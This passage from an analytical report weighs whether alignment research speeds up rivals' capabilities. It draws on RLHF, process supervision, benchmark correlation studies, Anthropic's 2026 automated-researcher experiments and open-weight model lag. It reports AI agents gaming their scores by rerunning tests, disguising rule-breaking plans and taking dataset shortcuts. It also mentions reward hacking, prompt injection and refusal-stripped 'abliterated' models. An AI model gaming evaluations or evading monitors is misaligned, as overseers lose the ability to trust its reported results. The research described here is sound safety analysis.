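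Researchers could also use interpretability during training. Nanda suggested using it to guide RLHF, for example by rewarding a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer. He expected this to improve both capabilities and alignment, but he wanted researchers to check whether it would break the interpretability methods and make failures harder to see. A model might learn to produce the rewarded internal patterns while still reasoning badly, in which case its developer would have a more useful product but a less reliable safety test.

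### Better grades for difficult work

Process supervision, which means grading each step of a model's work, is another alignment idea that improved performance. Leike was willing to accept a less capable automated researcher to train it on human judgments of each step, but in mathematics, grading the steps improved the results.

The best-known experiment is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues. As *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains, earlier researchers had trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution would reach the correct answer. The verifier therefore learned to approve solutions in which two mistakes cancelled out. Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark every step and trained the verifier to predict those marks. This improved performance by about 8% over grading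 only the final answer, but the human labels were expensive.

Later researchers reduced that cost. *Dyve* (2025) describes a verifier that reads a solution one step at a time and stops at the first error. It answers briefly for easy steps and reasons at length about hard ones. AI models helped find the errors and check the labels for its 117,000 training examples. The verifier was built to check AI reasoning more accurately.

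As process supervision spread, some versions lost part of its safety value. The method is attractive partly because it rewards a model for reasoning that people approve of, rather than for any trick that works. When an AI agent carries out a long task, however, it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some researchers therefore estimate each action's value from how the task turns out. This may train a more effective agent, but if the agent succeeds by cheating, the steps it took can also earn rewards.

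*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also points out that a model trained to grade steps can be fooled, much like one trained to grade final answers. The paper proposes having a program check each step against a formal rule. This works when a rule can define a correct step, but it helps less in judging whether a research plan is sensible or an explanation is honest.

Process supervision would probably have arrived soon without Lightman and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues had published research on step-by-step feedback in 2022, and any company training models to do mathematics had a reason to want more detailed feedback. Lightman and colleagues may therefore have advanced capabilities by only a few months. The same reasoning limits their credit for the safety gain.

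Scalable oversight research more generally contributes to both safety and capabilities. If people can grade difficult work more accurately, for example with the help of AI-written critiques like those OpenAI tested on summaries, they can also use the grades to train a model to do that work better. The safety benefit is largest when better grades expose errors or deception that ordinary training would have rewarded.

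### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

If safety and capability usually improve together, progress on a safety test may only show that models are getting more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this overlap in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected scores on 12 capability tests, in areas such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the combination of tests along which the models differed most. For 26 models trained to chat or follow instructions, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more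 capable models tend to be less safe by that measure.

| Safety measure | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
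| Calibration error | Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA in scalable oversight experiments. Ren and colleagues argued that many methods developed with such tests were really ways of improving performance on ordinary questions.

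That criticism is stronger against the benchmarks than against the methods. An experiment can hold a model fixed and use a difficult science test to see whether an AI critic helps people catch the model's mistakes. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers could hold the model fixed, but thought this would be hard to maintain once a benchmark became popular, because companies could raise their scores by training larger models.

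The correlations also don't show what happens when a developer applies a particular alignment method. Across the 26 models, those that did well on MT-Bench tended to be more capable in general. But when Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, people liked its answers much more even though its scores on some standard tests fell. Readers therefore can't use the correlation across models to predict how much a published finding will speed up a rival.

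A low or negative correlation also doesn't mean that a safety method is harmless to publish. More capable models were more sycophantic in this study, but a method for reducing sycophancy might still contain an insight into training that a rival could use elsewhere.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20.1% when they measured calibration error directly, but 95.5% with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. They left out interpretability, where many of the disputes about spillover arise, because the field lacked established benchmarks. They tested models available by 2024 and recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

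### Why these cases can't settle the ratio

The calculation in months requires estimates of how much a finding speeds up capabilities (c) and how much safety work it saves (s). For RLHF, Christiano's and Habryka's guesses put c between a few days and about eight weeks. Every major laboratory adopted RLHF, so the chance that rivals would use it was close to 100% for both safety and capabilities. By this test, developing RLHF was therefore worthwhile if it saved more time on safety work than it lost by bringing dangerous systems closer.

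Eight weeks is a low bar if RLHF made later alignment research possible, as Christiano believes, but a high one if it mainly made models pleasant to use and did little about the failures that most worry alignment researchers. Neither InstructGPT's lower rate of invented answers nor its popularity with users can be converted into months of safety work. The same problem arises with process supervision, whose 8% improvement measures performance in mathematics, and with H3, whose figures measure how well a model predicts text.

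These cases are also a biased sample. People argue about RLHF because ChatGPT was such a success, and about H3 because its designers named their inspiration. They don't argue about alignment papers that didn't help capabilities research, and leaving those out can make spillover look too common. They also don't argue about papers that engineers at private laboratories used without telling anyone, and leaving those out can make it look too rare.

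Even an unbiased sample of three findings is too small to show much about rare, exceptional ones. If one alignment finding in 20 gives capabilities a very large boost, three chosen at random have an 86% chance of including none of those. Choosing a famous success such as RLHF, on the other hand, may greatly overstate the effect of a typical finding.

A more reliable record would begin with a random sample of alignment papers, including rarely cited ones. Researchers could trace each paper's influence on later safety and capabilities work, then ask specialists how soon someone else would have found the same result. They would still need access to AI companies' internal records, because companies have little reason to tell competitors which safety papers helped them build better models.

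## What changes when an AI system does the research

An automated researcher logs every method it tries, whereas human researchers rarely leave a full record of who used their findings. This makes it easier to study whether alignment research spills over more when an AI system does it. The most detailed example so far is Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which AI agents looked for training methods to fix ten kinds of alignment failure.

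### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Each failure had its own team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Before a team started, four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote up the relevant methods as recipes. Each team member then read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model checked the agent's code against the rules, which banned test data and any copying from larger models. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agent posted its score and code to a shared forum and started again. A team stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if its scores leveled off.

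The score combined three to five public tests for each failure. For each test, Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean across tests. With two tests, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other scores 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, and was 82% for deception. Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

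The agents seem to have needed several tests at once for their improvements to carry over to tests they hadn't seen. When Anthropic gave one team a single test for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the material a model is reading), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on one related test and made the model worse on another.

The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could revise their ideas. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so luck probably inflated the agents' results. Researchers at frontier laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better than these 28. For these reasons, Anthropic treats the result not as a direct comparison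 but as support for a division of labor in which humans choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine them.

### Whether the methods made the models more capable

A developer deciding whether to publish such methods would want to know how much they improve capabilities, but Anthropic used its capability tests to catch losses. It gave each trained model 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions. It rejected a method only if the model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected.

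Among the ten winning methods, knowledge scores stayed flat or rose for eight, and math scores did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The ten runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same 200 prompts and some used the same model, but the pattern suggests that the methods reduce instruction-following performance.

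Other safety gains had more obvious drawbacks. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 across ten kinds of failure. A rejected method scored 48, but its model refused more harmless requests, and a rival would gain no capability from copying the method.

None of this rules out spillover. A method that raised math scores by five points would also have passed the check. More importantly, a rival can take a technique from a paper and use it for something else. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several benchmarks, yet it became a standard part of building commercial models.

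Anthropic's follow-up runs on sycophancy show what kind of technique a rival might take. When the agents could only train a model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. They closed 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions of another version of itself, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions. The winning method adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then used the adjusted version as the teacher. A company could try the same method on any behavior it knows how to adjust in this way, including commercially useful ones. Each variant had only one run, so the exact figures are unreliable.

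A rival could have found most of the techniques in published papers. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals built on one technique from 2023. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another standard approach. AI judges rated the winning methods for these two failures at 39 and 42 out of 100 for novelty, close to the human ideas at 36 and 41. If a rival can assemble a method from papers it already has, it gains less from seeing the finished version.

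Developers can also ask their agents for more originality. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected proposals it considered too predictable, and the winners' novelty ratings rose to 64 and 66. In audits, the new method for power-seeking was much safer than the earlier one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. An original method is harder for a rival to find independently, so pushing agents toward novelty may also increase the spillover from publishing their work.

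The number of methods tried also matters. If one alignment method in a thousand contained a major insight into capabilities, thirty human ideas would have a 3% chance of including at least one, while the agents' 1,601 methods would have an 80% chance. The real difference is smaller because many of the agents' methods were variations on each other. Even so, an automated researcher could produce less spillover per finding than a human team and still be more likely to produce a major insight, though somebody would have to notice it among so many results.

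### Aligning a stronger model in 60 hours

In the main experiment a strong model trained much weaker ones, but the plan for automated alignment eventually requires weaker models to train stronger ones. Anthropic therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable, scoring 156 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 158 for the early Opus 4.8.

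Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Anthropic scored them with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tests another in situations designed to provoke bad behavior. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers in the comparable stage of its training.

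Anthropic describes the winning data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison favors the new data, because the production procedure has to deal with more than the ten failures in the audit and because Sonnet 5 was working directly toward a high score on that audit. Nobody has checked whether extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks would undo the improvement.

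Still, even without the data, a rival learns from the result that a few thousand cheap examples can fix much of what this audit detects. In Leike's terms, that could reduce both the development tax and the time-to-deployment tax.

Publishing an alignment finding is mostly a capability gain for a rival that already does alignment work, and mostly a safety gain for one that doesn't. Suppose a new approach shortens the work by a month. A rival that normally spends three months aligning a model can release it a month earlier and move its staff to the next one, but the product may be no safer. A rival that normally skips alignment may decide that it is now quick enough to be worth doing. Publication then makes that rival's model safer and slightly delays its release.

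A rival could also use a small dataset to do well on a public audit, then advertise the score without looking for failures outside the audit. Its customers and regulators might relax even though the model was still dangerous.

### A safety result that also measures capability

The August study's targets, such as deception and sycophancy, are at least distinct from general ability. An earlier Anthropic experiment had a target that any company training models would want to reach. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong student would achieve if trained on accurate labels. If those figures are 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the student to 64.6%, and one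 that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset about which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% on the same dataset in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

Here, research that solves the alignment problem more completely also produces a better-performing model, and is therefore more useful for capabilities. A company that already has accurate labels gains little, because the method can at most match what those labels would achieve. But a reliable method would help a rival with tasks where expert labels are scarce or impossible to get.

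The agents' methods aren't yet very reliable. One of the best also worked on math and coding problems, but another worked on math and failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly and think a better way of drawing out the model's judgments might help. For now, a rival that copied the method would probably gain little capability.

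Some of the agents' apparent progress would have been useless to everyone. On the math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. These shortcuts raised the score without using the weak teacher or the student's own abilities. Wen and colleagues therefore used the preference dataset for the main search. A rival that copied one of these shortcuts would score higher on that dataset without getting a better model.

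### Reusing the research setup

Both experiments produced a working system for running research agents, which is more general than a training method. Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets and a sandbox for the agents to work in. Anthropic released the setup from the August study so that others could align their own models with it. A rival could replace the safety tests with coding tests, remove the rules it didn't need, and have the agents look for ways to improve its model's coding.

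This would be fairly cheap to try on small models. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per agent for each hour of work, including computing costs, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $5,300.

Anthropic also tested which parts of its setup mattered, by removing them and having the agents work on sycophancy again.

| Setup | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Full setup | 23.3% |
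| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a survey prepared in advance | 29.4% |

These figures favor letting agents share results and preparing a survey before they start, but each comes from a single run, and Anthropic warns that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps in the table. The agents even did better without the internet than with the full setup, which may well be chance. A rival would have to repeat the comparison many times to learn which parts of the setup it needed.

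In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the weak-to-strong experiment pointed toward an economy of machines that automatically improve their own performance on a growing range of tasks. He thought the important question was when these machines could propose their own research directions, which he considered the one meaningful role humans still had in this kind of work.

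Human direction helped in one of the two experiments but made little difference in the other. Wen and colleagues found that agents improved faster when each started from a different assigned direction. Agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few approaches. In the August study, Anthropic compared 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the results were similar. The newer study used a more capable model and a different kind of problem, either of which could explain the difference. Humans chose the goal and the tests in both experiments, so neither shows that agents can decide which research is worth doing.

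This matters for spillover because a developer has its best chance to avoid commercially useful topics before the work begins. Casper's advice to choose projects carefully is easy to follow if people set the research direction, but if agents set their own, the developer may have to rely more on screening their findings.

Releasing the setup would probably cause only modest spillover. Any frontier developer can give agents a forum, a leaderboard and a set of tests, so publication might save it a few weeks of engineering. The 30-minute experiments also suit small models better than frontier ones, where improvements may take long and expensive training runs to confirm. The setup comes with safety tests, and Anthropic had people inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each test before accepting it. A rival with no alignment team would be less likely to do that work itself, and the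 tests would be of little use for improving its coding model. A developer worried about spillover could therefore release the tests and withhold the agent system.

### Why capabilities may speed up more

Automation could favor capabilities even if nobody misuses an alignment finding. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where competent experts may disagree. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, and deciding what the results imply about a future model is fuzzy. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely test a powerful model this way, so they must rely more on judgment.

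*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) likewise suggests that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, particularly if models try to hide their misbehavior. Anthropic raises a similar concern about its own approach. Its agents could try more than a hundred methods for most failures because each took only half an hour to train. A failure that appears only when a model works on its own for several days would take far longer to study, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

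An automated researcher can widen a rival's safety shortfall if it speeds up a larger share of capabilities work than of safety work. Suppose the rival that is 8 months from a dangerous system but needs 12 months of safety work, a shortfall of 4 months, acquires an automated researcher that does measurable work ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. If 90% of its capabilities work is measurable, the 8 months shrink to about 1.5. If only half of its safety work is measurable, the 12 months shrink to 6.6. The shortfall grows to 5.1 months, and others have far less time to intervene.

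In this example, the shortfall stays at 4 months when 60% of the safety work is measurable. If 90% of the safety work were measurable too, it would take 2.3 months and the shortfall would fall to less than one month. The shortfall therefore depends more on how much of the alignment work researchers can learn to measure than on whether capabilities are easier to measure.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence that this share is more than trivial. Deception and jailbreaks once seemed difficult to define, and agents can now spend two days reducing them with little human help. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Each reliable new test would let agents work on another part of the problem. The test would also help rivals do that work, with little direct benefit to their capabilities.

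A test is useful only while a better score means a safer model. For two of the failures, Anthropic audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. On deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The agents' work to move from the middle to the top made no detectable difference in the audit. Anthropic audited only four methods for each failure, so the pattern may not hold generally.

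Agents can also raise a score dishonestly. Anthropic's monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent tested the same model again to get a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the format of the tests or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Only the repeated tests ever worked, and none of the 39 became a winning method. Agents working on capabilities could cheat in the same ways, but customers would soon notice if a coding model wrote bad code. A false improvement in safety may go unnoticed until the model has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

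That problem could grow if agents begin to design the tests as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen as automation progresses, and warn that a hidden flaw in a test would affect all later research that used the test to judge success. The rate at which agents produced new alignment tests would then be a poor measure of how much of the alignment problem they had made measurable.

There is less evidence about research without a clear score. Anthropic cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Chan and colleagues note that most evaluations of AI systems' research ability cover software engineering, and call for more evaluations of choosing research ideas and doing safety work such as interpretability. Without these, it is hard to tell whether agents are worse at open-ended alignment research than at open-ended capabilities research,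 where people also have to decide which questions matter.

### How to measure spillover directly

An easy first step would be to search the August study's records for capability gains. The evaluation program already tests trained models on knowledge, math and instruction following, so researchers could pick out the methods with the largest improvements and test them again on new questions. The second test is essential because even if none of the 1,601 methods had any real effect on math, about 40 would still score in the top 2.5% of the results expected by chance.

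That search would find only methods that made the trained model itself more capable. Measuring what a rival learns requires a controlled experiment, and AI agents make one possible because researchers can start many identical teams and give them different reading material. The agents' underlying model should predate the alignment findings, so that the findings aren't in its training data.

One group of teams would receive AI-produced alignment findings, another would receive the same number of human-produced ones, and a third would receive unrelated papers of similar length. Half the teams in each group would try to make a model more capable, and the other half would try to fix alignment failures. All teams would have the same computing budget, and the researchers would record how long each team took to reach a fixed score on hidden tests.

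Suppose the capabilities teams need 40 hours with unrelated papers and 36 with the AI findings, while the alignment teams need 40 hours with unrelated papers and 20 with the AI findings. The findings then save 4 hours of capabilities work and 20 hours of safety work. These hours wouldn't convert precisely into months at a frontier laboratory, but they would provide the first direct estimate of the ratio between s and c. Comparing them with the hours saved by teams given human findings would show whether AI-run research spills over more than human-run research.

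Single runs like those in Anthropic's test of its setup wouldn't be enough. If scores in repeated runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, researchers would need about 28 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Six kinds of run would take 168 runs. With five agents working for 48 hours in each run, at the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, the experiment would cost about $890,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

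The researchers would also have to repeat the most interesting results on larger models, since a method that works on a small model may have no effect in production. To include work that has no simple score, they could test agents on research that humans completed after the model's training cutoff, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. The researchers would know the answers, but the agents would have to make the same difficult judgments to reach them.

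Agents are an imperfect substitute for a rival's engineers, who have private data, unpublished methods and far more computing power. A finding that looks useless to a small team of agents might be what a large company needs for its next training run. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies survey their own staff and compare how much AI speeds up their safety teams with how much it speeds up the teams that train new models. The same survey could ask capabilities engineers which alignment findings they used in the past year and how much time each one saved.

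## Which findings rivals adopt, and how long a secret lasts

Experiments with AI agents could show how much a finding would help a rival that used it, but not whether rivals would adopt it or how soon they would have found it on their own. The best evidence on those points is what competitors have done with published safety methods and how quickly they have matched unpublished advances.

### What customers will pay for

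Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to its models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* he adds that a company without competitors would also have reason to avoid an expensive method. Customers pay less for a weaker model, and each day spent on alignment loses a day's income from people who would have bought the unaligned version.

Prices in 2026 suggest that Leike's figure is too strict for the best models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It costs about half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.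 People who still buy the expensive models are paying far more than 10% extra for quality, and might accept a modest alignment tax if the model remained the best available. People choosing between cheap models that do the same work are more likely to decide on price. The tax is therefore hardest to bear for companies that compete on price, including many open-weight developers.

### Two methods that spread

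A company with no interest in safety would still want most of the benefits of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The method resembles RLHF, except that another model compares the answers using written principles, called a constitution, so people mostly write principles instead of producing tens of thousands of labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on AI feedback are less harmful, make fewer things up and do better on some reasoning tasks than models trained with RLHF alone.

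DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, had adopted the approach by the end of 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning works very well when a program can check the answer, as in some math and coding problems, but that most requests can't be checked this way. For those, DeepSeek had the model vote on answers and used the votes as the reward. DeepSeek credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations and presents AI feedback as a way for language models to improve themselves. The report's section on the method gives no results for harmlessness.

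Those who think the alignment tax is negative would predict this, since a rival adopted a safety method because it improved the product. But the method makes a model only as safe as the principles in its constitution, and a company can include principles about clarity and helpfulness while leaving out those about harm. On the other hand, DeepSeek reports that it can steer the model by adding principles. If a regulator or a large customer demanded safer behavior, the company could add safety principles to a system it already runs, which should cost much less than building a new one.

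Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, spread by a different route. It trains reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to identify the relevant safety rules and reason about them first. *STAR-1* (2025) said that earlier studies had not supplied the policies or data needed to apply the method. Within about four months of OpenAI's paper, the STAR-1 team had made its own. The team used the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write eight safety policies, each with an objective and rules for responding. It then gave DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, requests with the matching policies and collected its reasoning and answers as training data. The finished dataset had only about a thousand examples.

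Other groups built larger or more varied datasets. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes several groups that used their datasets to improve the safety of models distilled from DeepSeek's. One team also proposed mixing examples of refusals with math problems so that the trained model would refuse fewer harmless requests. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), OpenAI's model generated its own training examples, whereas three later groups had one model teach another. Larger teachers gave safer answers, so a developer with a weak model could benefit from using someone else's strong model as the teacher.

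These teams wanted safer models and had no product to sell. Their work makes deliberative alignment easier for DeepSeek and its competitors to use, but it doesn't show that any of those companies have used it. There is much better evidence that companies adopted AI feedback, another published safety method, which improved their products.

### Safeguards that only cost money

Input and output classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. They use extra computing power, sometimes block legitimate requests, and don't make the main model better at anything. A company that hosts its own model can decide to accept these drawbacks. An open-weight developer can run classifiers on its own service, but it can't make anyone who downloads the model use them.

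The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that too. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models whose refusals third parties have removed. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Staffordshire, told the site that this makes a model more willing to answer but no more capable. A paper on better classifiers would therefore do little to make an open-weight model safer, even if the model's developer cared about safety and read the paper carefully.

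Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is a safeguard that does survive release, though it can reduce capability. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from the data and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

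This is a limited counterexample to the claim that rivals ignore findings that would put them at a disadvantage. Moonshot tried to remove a specific ability while keeping general coding skills, so most customers may lose nothing they would have paid for. The filtered model also remained better at hacking than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the figures come from a launch announcement, which outsiders could not check until the company released the weights. Regulation may also have influenced the decision. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the announcement. That was probably too late to affect how Moonshot trained the model, but the company may have expected the proposal.

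The earlier Kimi K3 fits the pattern of selective adoption better. It ranked sixth overall in a survey by the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei and the American company Weights & Biases. It ranked eighth for avoiding unexpected mistakes, which a customer would notice every day, but only 33rd for refusing unethical or criminal requests and 70th for handling inappropriate content. The rankings don't show whether Moonshot tried published safety methods and failed or never tried them.

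A rival also needs people who can use the research. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and is recruiting researchers for it, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with such a team is more likely to read a safety paper for its safety use. In the calculation in months, that would raise p, the chance that a rival adopts a finding's safety use. The 50% in that example seems reasonable for a method that earns or saves a company at least what it costs, but optimistic for one like output classifiers.

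### How far behind rivals are

The value of keeping a finding secret depends partly on how soon rivals would catch up anyway. Most estimates of this lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities in October.

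The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported results level with those of systems only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any scores, and two were not public, which makes it hard for a developer to train toward the answers.

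*How far behind are open models* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. For each one, it records when a closed model first reached a given score and how many months later an open model did.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
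| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 | CAISI |

The longer figures are probably more accurate for difficult work. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models* says the gap on real tasks is probably larger still. It also says the measured gap could be too large, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and a faulty installation would make a model look worse than it is.

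General comparisons can be misleading about how far behind a rival is in a specific area, such as cyber capability. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on important benchmarks, and Axios treated this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. For someone worried about spillover of dangerous abilities, the lag in those abilities therefore matters more than the overall score.

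None of these estimates covers the leader's closest rivals, which also keep their weights private. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within about three points of each other, while the average gap to open-weight models was eight points. A developer that keeps a secret to stay ahead of another large American laboratory has a much shorter lead to protect.

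Secrecy is also not the only cause of the lag, since a rival may know exactly how a model works and still lack the chips to build one like it. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model, Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. The cost of training such a large model may explain much of that delay. A lag of four months therefore doesn't mean that an individual secret lasts four months.

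### How methods get out

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways a method can reach competitors. Researchers gossip, or take what they know to a new employer. Engineers piece a method together from whatever its inventor has made public. Sometimes the news that a method works is enough, because other laboratories put more effort into a problem once they know someone has solved it. The newsletter compares this effect to the four-minute mile.

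Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its detailed architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's accuracy at about 80% and AlphaFold 2's at about 90%, and estimates that the academics used roughly half as much computing. The details DeepMind had withheld probably gave it some advantage, but they didn't stop a much smaller group from getting close.

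Rivals can also train on a model's outputs. Based on Anthropic's accusation against the Chinese company MiniMax, Epoch AI estimates that this might provide 100 billion tokens, from ten million exchanges with Claude at about 10,000 tokens each. About 4 billion tokens were enough to teach smaller models to imitate R1. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on competition math problems, compared with R1's 79.8%, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

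A rival can copy the effects of some alignment findings by training on a model's outputs. For example, if a laboratory discovers how to make a model admit uncertainty, a rival can train on the model's careful answers without learning how the laboratory produced them. Outputs don't show how to detect deception from a model's internal activity, so a rival would have to learn that method from a person or a paper, or invent it. Even copied behavior may be incomplete, because the rival chooses which answers to train on and can discard the refusals.

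Epoch AI doubts that borrowed knowledge can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so reading other people's results hasn't replaced their own search for what works. Even a rival that learned a new method instantly would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

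The training delay matters for the publication decision because it happens with or without secrecy. Suppose a rival needs one month to work out an unpublished method and three months to train with it. It will match the leader after four months, or after three if the leader publishes on the first day. Secrecy therefore accounts for one month of the four-month lag.

### The o1 secret

OpenAI's first reasoning model is the best-documented case of rivals reproducing a method its inventor withheld. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that longer reasoning gave better answers. It didn't publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made it harder for rivals to train their own models on that reasoning.

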